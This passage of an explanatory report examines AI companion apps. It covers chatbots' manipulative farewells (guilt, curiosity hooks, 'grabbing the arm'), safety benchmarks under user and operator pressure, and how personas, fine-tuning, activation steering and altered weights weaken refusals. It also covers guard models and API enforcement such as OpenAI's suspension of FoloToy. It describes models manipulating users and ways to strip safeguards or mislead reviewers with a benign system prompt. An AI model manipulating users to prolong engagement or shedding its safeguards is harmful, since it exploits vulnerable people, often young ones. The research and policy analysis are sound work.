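| "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
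| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% even without the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The widely quoted "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages sent after the curiosity hook, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Some of the increase in messages comes from the wording, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back, while a polite farewell needs no reply. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who really wanted to leave.

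De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they felt when they read the reply, and tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits people sending a quick retort. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra engagement.

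The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. More than 40% of users answered politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. These findings undermine the assumption behind Chai's reward model, that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves.

A separate experiment with 1,160 people tested the curiosity hook after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. People who received it reported no more enjoyment than those who got a neutral farewell, and it worked equally well after both lengths of conversation. So an operator doesn't need months of intimacy, or much stored memory, to delay someone's exit. Guilt might well work better on a user who has been attached to a character for a year, but none of these experiments could test that.

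### What manipulation costs the firm

Some of these tactics could hurt the company that uses them. People who read the possessive and needy lines were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. They also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit. The average rating was 17 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 37 after the message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. A few participants from the earlier experiment had complained on Reddit unprompted, and one said the chatbot reminded them of an abusive former partner.

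De Freitas and colleagues detected no such penalty for the curiosity hook, the most effective line, so companies have less reason to police themselves. Readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but not by enough to make them want to leave. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are not very good at noticing this tactic. In an April 2026 summary of the research, De Freitas and colleagues add that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

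These ratings come from people who imagined using a fictional app and read one exchange, so what they say about leaving may not match what they would do. Still, the incentive looks bad, because a company that tested farewells on its own users and kept whatever raised engagement without increasing cancellations would probably end up with curiosity hooks, which users are least likely to report. The apps in the audit had not reached that point, since they used guilt and restraint about twice as often as the curiosity hook. That fits the idea that many of the replies came from models acting out a role rather than from careful optimization.

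### Benefits, and two weeks of use

Companions also do people some good. In earlier work, De Freitas and others found that talking to one reduced loneliness, largely because people felt heard. The 16 users Deng and colleagues interviewed described similar benefits. Over several months, one had learned to organize their thoughts and calm their nerves. Another felt comforted during chats but then realized they would rather talk to the character than to people, "and that realization feels bad".

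Deng and colleagues then followed the 102 users of their rebuilt service. The participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, reporting their mood with emojis, and then stopped for a week. They filled in a standard eight-question depression questionnaire at the start and after each week. The researchers sorted them into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

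Mood tended to rise during each day's session, and it rose significantly in three of the four groups. Over the week of use, depression scores fell among the 23 people who started with high levels of all three problems and among ten with milder distress. But nobody was assigned to go without a companion, and people who join a study when they feel low often improve anyway.

The evidence of harm is weaker than Deng and colleagues suggest. They report that depression scores in the mildly distressed group rose again after the companion was taken away, and they call the change significant (p = 0.040). But their test statistic, Z = 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, so chance could easily explain the change in a group of ten. They also found that mood declined over the first six days among the 12 people whose main problem was anxiety. That result is significant on its own, but they tested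 several stretches of days for each group, so some results like it would be likely by chance.

The type of character seemed to matter. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group, while romantic and antagonistic characters had more mixed effects. Since participants chose their own characters, the difference may partly reflect who chose each type.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 24% of the exchanges in the healthiest group, mostly for violence and harassment, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more vulnerable groups. An operator who used these flags to find users in trouble would therefore have looked mainly at the healthiest group.

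The study lasted two weeks and excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition, and its service had no paywalls or "I miss you" emails. It is therefore better evidence about companion characters in general than about engagement-maximizing ones. A longer trial that randomly assigned people to a companion with or without manipulative farewells would provide much stronger evidence about the latter.

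### Where Character.AI's younger users went

In 2025 Character.AI, which faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, barred under-18s from talking to its chatbots. Many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and the operators of smaller sites went there to recruit them. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," Colley told the Bureau. He said HereHaven's core users were aged 16 to 25, "give or take". Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages where he can promote Seewa AI. Luong says his first 10,000 users came from Character.AI communities almost immediately, through his comments on Reddit posts and a few TikTok influencers he paid.

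Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed required only a ticked box as proof of age. Luong's site collected no data on age, though he believed its users were "on the younger side". He said most chats were romantic or sexual roleplay. The Bureau also found characters on these platforms built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner".

Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI with his wife in Romania, has taken more precautions than some operators. He raised the minimum age from 13 to 16, and the couple personally read the content their system flags. But he said stronger age verification would only drive users away. The first operator of that size to adopt a real age check would lose customers to the others.

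Nobody knows how many teenagers moved. The evidence comes from a few operators, who have reason to exaggerate their growth, and some of Character.AI's users would have tried other sites anyway. Even if only a minority left, they would have moved from a large company that regulators and courts could easily identify to sites that one person can build in three weeks. Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the research firm Graphika, told the Bureau that some users have stopped relying on operators and are teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards.

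## How much of the safeguard survives a new persona

Writing a new character card doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the developer trained into them can still shape the replies. A new persona therefore shouldn't automatically remove the safeguards, and in the better models it mostly doesn't. In a 2026 test of ten models playing companions, though, the share of conversations with harmful behaviour ranged from about 4% for the safest model to 43% for the least safe.

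Some operators go beyond writing a card and train the model further, for instance on romantic dialogue, which changes the weights and can unintentionally damage safeguards. Others use a copy whose weights someone has deliberately altered so that it stops refusing. Both methods weaken the safeguard more than a new prompt does.

### Ordinary characters and pushy users

The ten-model test comes from *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examines what a model does when it plays a companion and the user pushes it towards harmful behaviour. The test covers 13 harms. Some are about content, such as hate speech and self-harm, while four are about how the companion treats the user: disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity. For each harm, the researchers created 100 imaginary users from attributes such as age, mood and money troubles. GPT-4o then wrote each user a matching companion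 and a two-sentence scenario, making 1,300 settings.

Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the specific harm being tested. The model under test saw only the character card and the conversation so far. Each model went through every setting four times, in dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each dialogue unsafe if the character engaged in the target behaviour, and safe if the character declined or steered away. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators (a score of 0.95 out of 1).

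The unsafe rate is the share of completed dialogues that the judge marked unsafe.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe at one turn | Unsafe at seven turns | Average over the four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 1.24% | 5.39% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 3.49% | 8.12% | 6.70% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 2.72% | 9.86% | 6.99% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Open | 3.73% | 9.62% | 7.97% |
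| MiniMax-M3 | Open | 2.63% | 18.45% | 11.54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | 9.00% | 32.21% | 22.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 12.02% | 38.98% | 27.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 16.93% | 49.84% | 36.48% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | Closed | 23.18% | 51.06% | 40.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 23.02% | 57.91% | 43.18% |
| Average | | 9.80% | 28.14% | 20.68% |

Keeping the weights closed doesn't make a model safe in this role. The open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro, from Xiaomi, did better than three of the five closed models. Training seems to matter much more. OpenAI made both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the newer model's unsafe rate is about a tenth of the older one's. (An operator who has downloaded an older open-weight model gets no such improvement unless they replace it.)

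Longer conversations became unsafe more often. Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 16% had failed at the character's first reply, and 44% failed after the third. So a tester who asked only one question would miss most of these failures.

The figures for different lengths aren't fully comparable, though. If 16% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues failed at the first reply, then about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues did, which is about half the unsafe rate in one-turn dialogues. Perhaps the simulated user pushed harder when it had only one turn.

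Liao and colleagues also conclude that companion-specific harms persist even in the safest models. Across the five best performers, the unsafe rate averaged 9.5% for the four relational harms and 6.4% for the other nine. But infidelity accounts for nearly all of that gap. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, failed 27% of the time on infidelity. The other three relational harms (disregard, control and manipulation) average about 6.5%, almost the same as the nine non-relational harms. These five models seem to resist a user who presses for manipulation about as well as they resist one who presses for hate speech.

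The main limitation is that none of these characters was written to manipulate users. GPT-4o designed each companion to suit its user, and all the pressure came from the user. The results therefore describe an ordinary persona with a difficult user, and are little evidence of what happens when an operator instructs a character to make people feel guilty.

### What the character itself contributes

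Liao and colleagues didn't run the same dialogues without a character card, so their results can't show how much of the misbehaviour came from the persona. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) includes that comparison. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers inserted questions from a safety test that mixes dangerous questions (how to kill a neighbour) with similarly worded harmless ones (how to kill a Python script).

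At first, a model given a persona answered more of the dangerous questions than the same model without one. It also refused more of the harmless ones. As the dialogue went on, the persona faded and the model refused dangerous questions more often, approaching its usual rate.

This looks like the opposite of what Liao and colleagues found, since their models got worse as dialogues got longer. The user's behaviour probably explains the difference. Luz de Araujo and colleagues filled their long dialogues with interview questions and ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread, and nobody pressed the character to misbehave. Without that pressure, the models drifted back towards the assistant their developers had trained. Commercial operators have good reason to prevent that drift. Tolan, for example, rebuilds the model's whole input on every turn, including the persona card, so its characters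 may never drift this way.

Companion apps have done badly in tests that simulate users in crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares them with general assistants, counting a trial as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five red flags. The rate was 77% for Replika and between 85% and 92.5% for three Character.AI characters, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

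The underlying model, or the way the service had trained it, probably contributed more to this gap than the personas did. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, scored 82.5%, about as badly as the companions. The three Character.AI characters were a therapist, a bully and a friend, and the therapist did worst. If the character were the main influence, the therapist and the bully should have scored much further apart.

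The typical failure in these products is excessive agreement. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, collected 1,586 exchanges with Character.AI and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Replies were most often harmful when the character supported and mirrored a user in a high-risk state. When such a user expressed an intention to do something risky, about 60% of these supportive replies were harmful. Outright hostility was much less of a problem.

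### A guard model for companions

Liao and colleagues turned the failures from their test into training data for a guard model, a separate program that reads a conversation and labels the character's latest reply. They cut each failed dialogue at its first bad reply, using the text before that reply as an example of safe behaviour and the same text with the reply added as an example of unsafe behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight moderation model, on about 16,800 such examples to make CompanionGuard.

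The researchers scored CompanionGuard with F1, which combines the share of harmful replies that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct (100 is perfect). Averaged over the 13 harms and the "safe" label, CompanionGuard scored 68, while the best existing guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 37. The other two existing guards scored zero on all four relational harms, even when given the same list of harms to look for. CompanionGuard scored 78 on control, but only 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard.

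CompanionGuard is less impressive at simply judging whether a reply is safe. It scored 77 on that task, but 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every reply would have scored 76. False alarms would matter much more in a working app, where harmful replies should be rarer. Claude Sonnet 5 also produced the labels, so CompanionGuard may have learned some of that model's quirks along with the harms.

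CompanionGuard's score for telling safe from unsafe fell to 59 on 2,123 real Replika conversations, which Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) collected from users' Reddit posts for *AICompanionBench*. The model it was built from scored only 30. Ren and Ebrahimi also tested 20 general-purpose models as judges of the same conversations and found that current models could be effective at spotting explicit harm but were limited at spotting implicit harm, the form that manipulation usually takes.

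A guard model has one clear advantage over trained dispositions, which is that it is separate from the character, so no persona can override it. But the operator has to install it, and one who wants a clingy character has no reason to.

### Operators who ask for manipulation

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a hostile operator. It used 1,000 scenarios in which someone asks an assistant for help, for instance with a life decision, a purchase or a painful emotion. GPT-4o played the person for four turns, and a second copy of GPT-4o scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Across 13,000 dialogues with 13 models, the bluntest strategies, denying facts and persisting in the denial, never appeared. Subtler strategies did appear, including a form of sycophancy with an average score above 3.

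The researchers then reran the scenarios on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, with extra instructions to the assistant. The goal-driven instructions told it to put some outcome first, such as steering the user to a particular option, keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. The benign instructions told it to be objective and to respect the user's autonomy.

| Strategy | Change in DeepSeek-V3.2's score, goal-driven instructions | Change in DeepSeek-V3.2's score, benign instructions |
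|---|---|---|
| Dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |

Under pressure to get a result, DeepSeek-V3.2 made up fewer facts but appealed more to the user's feelings. That is bad for companion apps, because emotional appeals are harder for an outsider to check than fabricated facts.

The increases are small on a ten-point scale, and the benign instructions had a larger effect than the harmful ones. This may be partly because the baseline in every scenario already included a private instruction that set the assistant's main objective, which the benign instructions could counteract. Even so, a single paragraph from a well-meaning operator made DeepSeek-V3.2 noticeably less manipulative on these measures.

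A new persona barely changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. Some individual scores moved, but those for the most overt strategies and for the simulated user's ability to resist did not. This is the result one would hope for, since the developer's Model Spec doesn't let operators make the model encourage emotional reliance, but the test can't show that this rule is the reason. The simulated user was also a language model, and a lonely person might resist less.

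Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison with real people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About two-thirds of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden system prompt instructing it to argue for one side. The prompt also instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half. The remaining participants read one-sided information cards.

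The researchers checked only the policy conversations for manipulative tactics. When the instructions called for manipulative cues, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one. The other 70% weren't refusals, since a reply can argue a case without manipulating anyone. When Gemini was given only the hidden goal, 8.8% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue. Appeals to guilt were among the three most common cues, and companion apps also use them to keep users from leaving. Gemini 3 Pro's training evidently didn't stop it from manipulating people on an operator's orders.

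More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. The version told to manipulate was better at strengthening existing beliefs about investments and at reversing existing beliefs about supplements. A rule that only forbids operators from asking for manipulation would miss part of the problem, because a hidden goal alone produced some manipulative replies and, on policy, just as much persuasion. None of these conversations involved a companion or an emotional bond, so we can't tell from them how well guilt works on someone attached to a character.

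An earlier and broader test had similar results. In late 2025 Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, released HumaneBench, which runs models through 800 scenarios with and without instructions about the user's wellbeing. According to HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?*, every model behaved acceptably by default, and scores rose by an average of 17% when instructions favoured humane behaviour. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that 67% of the 15 models turned harmful when told to disregard people's interests. Four held up: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

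All of these models now have successors. But the three tests together are strong evidence that a model can resist a hostile operator, since several models from two developers did. They also suggest that operators could probably find a compliant model without much difficulty.

### Traits that resist, and traits that don't

Someone who runs a model on their own machines can also change its personality without a prompt, by pushing its internal activity in a direction that corresponds to a trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *PERSONA* for ten traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and rated how strongly each trait showed in the replies on a scale from 0 to 100.

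Pushes of the same strength raised "careless" from 2.8 to 83.8 but "self-interested" only from 7.7 to 12.6. Feng and colleagues conclude that safety training protects the model against openly antisocial traits but not against risky ones.

The model normally answered 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. When steered to be careless, it answered 29.1%, and an "inventive" version answered 29.8%, while the self-interested version stayed close to normal at 25.9%. Some traits made the model safer, and a "nervous" version answered 21.1%. These shifts are modest, but they suggest that an operator could weaken refusals slightly by picking a trait that sounds harmless, such as "inventive", which many people would want in a companion.

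The apparent resistance to selfishness may not be general. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues got Llama 3 8B to score 4.75 out of 5 on the same end of the scale, which they call "antagonistic" there, and a plain written instruction produced the same score. The two experiments used different models, questions and judges, so they aren't directly comparable, but Llama 3 8B clearly had no strong barrier against playing an antagonist. The Qwen result may also reflect how the researchers derived each direction, which was from the model's own replies when told to show the trait. If Qwen's replies were only weakly selfish, the direction extracted from them would have been weak too.

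### Further training

Further training can damage a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, complied with harmful requests more often after being trained on school maths problems, sentences labelled by sentiment, and computer code. Adding some harmful examples to the data increased their compliance further. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its models can't solve this by screening the customers' data, because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples pass through a filter for harmful ones.

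Companion operators have a particular problem because they usually want their chatbots to be warm. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research which found that training a model on warm replies made it less accurate and raised sycophancy, its tendency to agree with and flatter the user, by 11 percentage points. Models trained this way also complied with harmful requests in an affectionate tone. This resembles the failure that Juneja and Lomidze found on Character.AI, where characters went along with users they should have challenged. An operator who tries to make a companion kind could therefore make it unsafe without meaning to.

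In the worst case, a model has no safety training left for a persona prompt to strengthen. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote a "Safety Monitor" persona and found that it strengthened ordinary models' refusals, raising the refusal rate on one set of adversarial requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. They then tested two models that DeepSeek had made by retraining Qwen and Llama models to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its own R1. These refused nothing under any persona, including the Safety Monitor. The retraining data had contained no safety examples, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the retraining had destroyed the original models' safety training and that a persona "can only amplify behaviors that survived the training".

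An operator can also begin with a base model, as Chai did with GPT-J, and then there is no safety training to lose.

Further training can also add safeguards. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning* describes training data written in the voice of a less agreeable character, which produced a model that refuses warmly. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model's weights to defend against users who try to talk it out of its rules. An operator who wants a safe companion can therefore have one with some extra work and testing, but nothing in the technology requires operators to do that work.

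### Altered weights

People who set out to remove a model's safeguards can do it quickly. In 2024, *Badllama 3* reported stripping the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 within minutes. Users don't need that skill, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered, as some of OpenCharacter's users did.

*Badllama 3* measured responses to harmful requests, which leaves open how the altered model otherwise treats users. A model that no longer refuses anything might still say a polite good night by default, since refusing requests and treating users decently are different habits. But if a card tells the character to sulk, there is little reason to expect such a model to object. GPT-5.4 resisted a hostile operator by declining part of an instruction, and the alteration removes the tendency to decline.

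| What changes | Refusals of harmful content | Limits on conduct, such as not manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only, with an ordinary character | Mostly persist in the better models, though less well under sustained pressure | Persist about as well as refusals in the five safest models tested |
| The prompt only, with instructions to manipulate | Not what these tests measured | Held in GPT-5.4 and a few others; gave way in DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and most models in HumaneBench |
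| Further training | Weaken even with harmless data, and can disappear | Probably weaken if the operator trains for warmth; can improve if the operator trains for safety |
| Weights altered to stop refusals | Largely gone | Untested; any polite defaults probably last until a prompt overrides them |

Filters and guard models survive all four changes, but only where someone other than the hostile party runs them.

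In the first of the four deployments, where an app calls a closed model through an API, the operator can normally change only the prompt and use whatever fine-tuning the model developer sells. The developer's training therefore still has a large influence on the model's replies, although an operator can get round some of it by requesting several replies and showing the most engaging one. An operator running an open-weight model on its own servers, or a person running one at home, can make every change in the table. On a site where users attach their own model, the possible changes depend on which model the user chooses.

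An operator's choice of model may matter more than anything on the character card. An operator that downloads MiMo V2.6 Pro and gives it an ordinary companion persona keeps most of Xiaomi's safeguards without extra work. Based on the CompanionSafe averages, the same companion on Qwen3-32B would misbehave about six times as often under pressure.

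## API terms, monitoring and suspension

Every reply from a Tolan character comes from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can read the prompts Portola sends and cut off its access. Any company that serves a closed model to operators can do the same.

A company that offers a model through an API sets its conditions in a usage policy, which the operator accepts on opening an account. The company then monitors prompts and replies, partly with classifiers, programs that label text as, say, sexual or violent. If a classifier or an outside complaint points to a violation, the company can act against the account. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, penalties can include a warning, slower or limited access, suspension and termination.

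### What operators agree to

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid anyone to use its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". OpenAI defines neither phrase. These rules bind the operator, whereas the Model Spec describes how the model should behave.

Anthropic is a little more precise. It bans products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The EU's AI Act has a similar prohibition, but it applies only if the technique is also likely to cause harm. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers to obey the EU prohibition.

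These differences matter for companion apps. Suppose an operator has its character say "I want to say one more thing" at every goodbye. This looks like a violation under OpenAI's wording, since the line exists to manipulate people into staying. Under Anthropic's, someone would have to decide whether curiosity impairs the user's decision to leave. Under the EU's, they would also have to decide whether an extra minute and a half of chat is likely to hurt anyone.

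| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | General ban, no definition | Ban on techniques that impair decision-making, and on deception meant to cause emotional harm | Operators must follow a separate Prohibited Use Policy |
| Companion products | No specific rule | No specific rule, but a ban on erotic chats | No specific rule |
| Products for minors | Permits them, but bans sexual or violent roleplay and age-inappropriate content | Permits them under extra guidelines | Bans them, along with any service that under-18s are likely to use |
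| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | No specific rule | Every consumer chatbot must do so, at the start of each session or in the interface | No specific rule |

The last column comes from Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). Google has the strictest rule on minors of the three. HereHaven's operator says his core users are 16 to 25, which would bar the site from running on Gemini.

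None of the three documents has a rule about goodbyes, emotional dependence or messages to absent users. Anyone enforcing a standard on these would have to rely on their general wording about manipulation.

### Opening an account

Until October 2022, OpenAI made operators wait for approval after submitting an app for review, according to the changelog of its usage policies. In November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their apps, and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods.

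The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, signed up with five companies to test how much checking they still do. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes the results, which PIRG published in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

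PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a children's teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. One of the platforms was Anthropic's, so its question didn't stop PIRG. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten NBC News report, adds that Anthropic's extra guidelines on minors never appeared to people who registered as individuals rather than organizations.

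R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they're making a product for children. This seems a modest request, since a company could probably compile much of the list from system prompts. An operator who wants the model to play a teddy bear for a five-year-old has to say so there.

### What a system prompt shows and what it hides

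A system prompt is often the company's most direct evidence of an operator's aims. If an operator writes that the character should act hurt whenever the user leaves, the aim is fairly clear. A card describing a jealous lover is harder to interpret, because some users choose such characters knowingly.

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims about how well these prompts control a model. In some studies, prompts reduced unsafe output or kept a model to an organization's policy. In others, models lost track of their instructions in long conversations or followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

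Governing chatbots through prompts assumes that a reader can infer the author's intent from the text and that the text predicts the model's behaviour. Neumann and colleagues conclude that neither assumption reliably holds. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a standard but the system behaves differently. Policymakers already use prompts as evidence. American procurement guidance lets vendors disclose them to show political neutrality, and under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, developers give them to evaluators. Neither scheme requires a record of how the prompt changes, even though an operator can rewrite it in minutes.

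An operator could easily mislead a reviewer by writing "always respect the user's wish to leave" in the system prompt while still using a reward model to pick the most engaging draft.

Paywalls and subscription screens never appear in a prompt, so the company serving the model doesn't see them. It might see the text of an "I miss you" email if the operator has the model write it, but not if the operator fills in a template.

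A model provider could detect some tricks by comparing successive requests, because operators usually send the conversation back to the model with each new message. If an app replaced the model's farewell with its own line and the user answered, the next request would contain a line the model never wrote. If the app had requested four drafts, the next request would include the one it showed the user. This check might no longer work if the operator sent summaries instead of the full conversation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention such a check in their policies.

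Model companies could also count how many of an account's replies a classifier flags as manipulative. Classifiers are poor at judging single replies, but an account with many users produces thousands. Suppose a weak classifier catches only 40% of manipulative farewells and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 farewells from an operator that manipulates nobody, it would raise 50 flags. If 30% of the farewells were manipulative, about the rate De Freitas and colleagues found for Replika, it would raise 155. The company could easily tell the two accounts apart, even though it couldn't trust any single flag.

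### The teddy bear

The best-documented suspension involves Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy in Singapore. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 PIRG reported that the bear had explained sexual fetishes in detail to its testers and then asked which would be most fun to explore. Owners could switch the bear to a model from the French developer Mistral, and with that model it told testers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

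PIRG announced on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". FoloToy took all its AI toys off sale.

The teddy bears were back on sale about a week later. According to Knutsson's *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*, FoloToy said it had spent the week on testing and had strengthened its content filters. Its website now offered owners two versions of GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, inferred from this that OpenAI's suspension was over, although neither company confirmed it. AFP reported that FoloToy's website named a different supplier, the Coze platform owned by ByteDance.

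OpenAI's later account contradicts the headline about restored access. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might be lying, have opened a new account under another name, or be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The last would also make the advertisement false, since GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model. The bear certainly went back on sale, but it is unknown whether it ever regained access to OpenAI's servers.

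When PIRG tested FoloToy's Kumma bear again in December, the toy no longer taught children to light matches or discussed kinks, according to the Ars Technica report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. But within a few weeks FoloToy had also faced bad publicity, lost sales and possibly changed models, so it's hard to say how much the suspension contributed to the improvement.

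OpenAI says it runs classifiers to help keep its services from harming minors. It suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, so any earlier flags from the classifiers evidently hadn't led it to do so. PIRG also found that two of the toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), but OpenAI's statement on the suspension cited only the rule about minors. The case shows that OpenAI will cut off an operator over sexual conversations with children once the press is asking about it. It is weak evidence that any company would do the same over a chatbot that discourages adults from leaving.

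A second case from the same Ars Technica report shows how an operator can be hard to find. PIRG reported sexual conversations with a toy from the company Alilo. OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain, but was investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through its API. Alilo might have been using another firm's account, or a model other than the one it advertised.

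By March 2026, PIRG had found more than 20 toys on sale whose sellers claimed they used OpenAI's models, and five whose sellers claimed they used Google's, although Google bans the use of its models in products for minors. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the product names or named both companies. But only the companies that serve the models can check the claims. Google didn't respond to NBC's request for comment.

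### What the public learns

All three companies publish their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the penalties, and OpenAI offers an appeal. None of the three documents commits its company to reporting how many operators it has warned or suspended, under which rules, or for how long. Even in FoloToy's case, OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. An outsider therefore can't tell whether any operator has ever lost its account for breaking the ban on manipulation.

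Outsiders could test whether OpenAI notices violations of its rules, but OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". A research group that built a possessive companion on the API to see whether OpenAI noticed would risk losing its account. OpenAI could help by exempting researchers who report what they find and by publishing the number of enforcement actions under each rule. Neither step would require it to reveal anyone's conversations.

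### Who should test the personas

In their two-week study of companion users, Deng and colleagues propose dividing the testing between the model developer and the platform (the operator). They complain that developers' published safety tests rarely vary the persona. The tests typically use a few fixed settings, such as a helpful assistant or a shopping assistant, so developers learn little about how the model behaves as a romantic partner or a villain.

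Deng and colleagues propose that the model developer test a wide range of personas and disclose where safety fails, while the operator audits the prompts, memory settings and other features it uses. Each would be responsible for the part it controls. They expect the work to be manageable because developers could adapt the automated attack tests they already run.

The developer's half looks practical. Liao and colleagues have already run such a test on ten models, and their results would help any operator choose one. The tests should also include operators who ask for manipulation, as Yue and colleagues' did, because a test of ordinary characters could miss a model that manipulates only when instructed to. Publishing the results could help an operator who wants a compliant model find one, but such an operator can already do that by trying a few.

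The operator's half is harder because users write the characters on many sites, so the operator would have to check a sample or wait for complaints. Noé Campo runs Seewa AI alone and probably has neither the time nor much reason to audit his own retention emails. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing prompts against clear thresholds before release and recording changes so that others can repeat the tests. A model developer could make this a condition of access for companion apps above a certain size, and supply the tests. OpenAI's old review process shows that a company can require approval in advance, though OpenAI had far fewer customers then.

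### Objections

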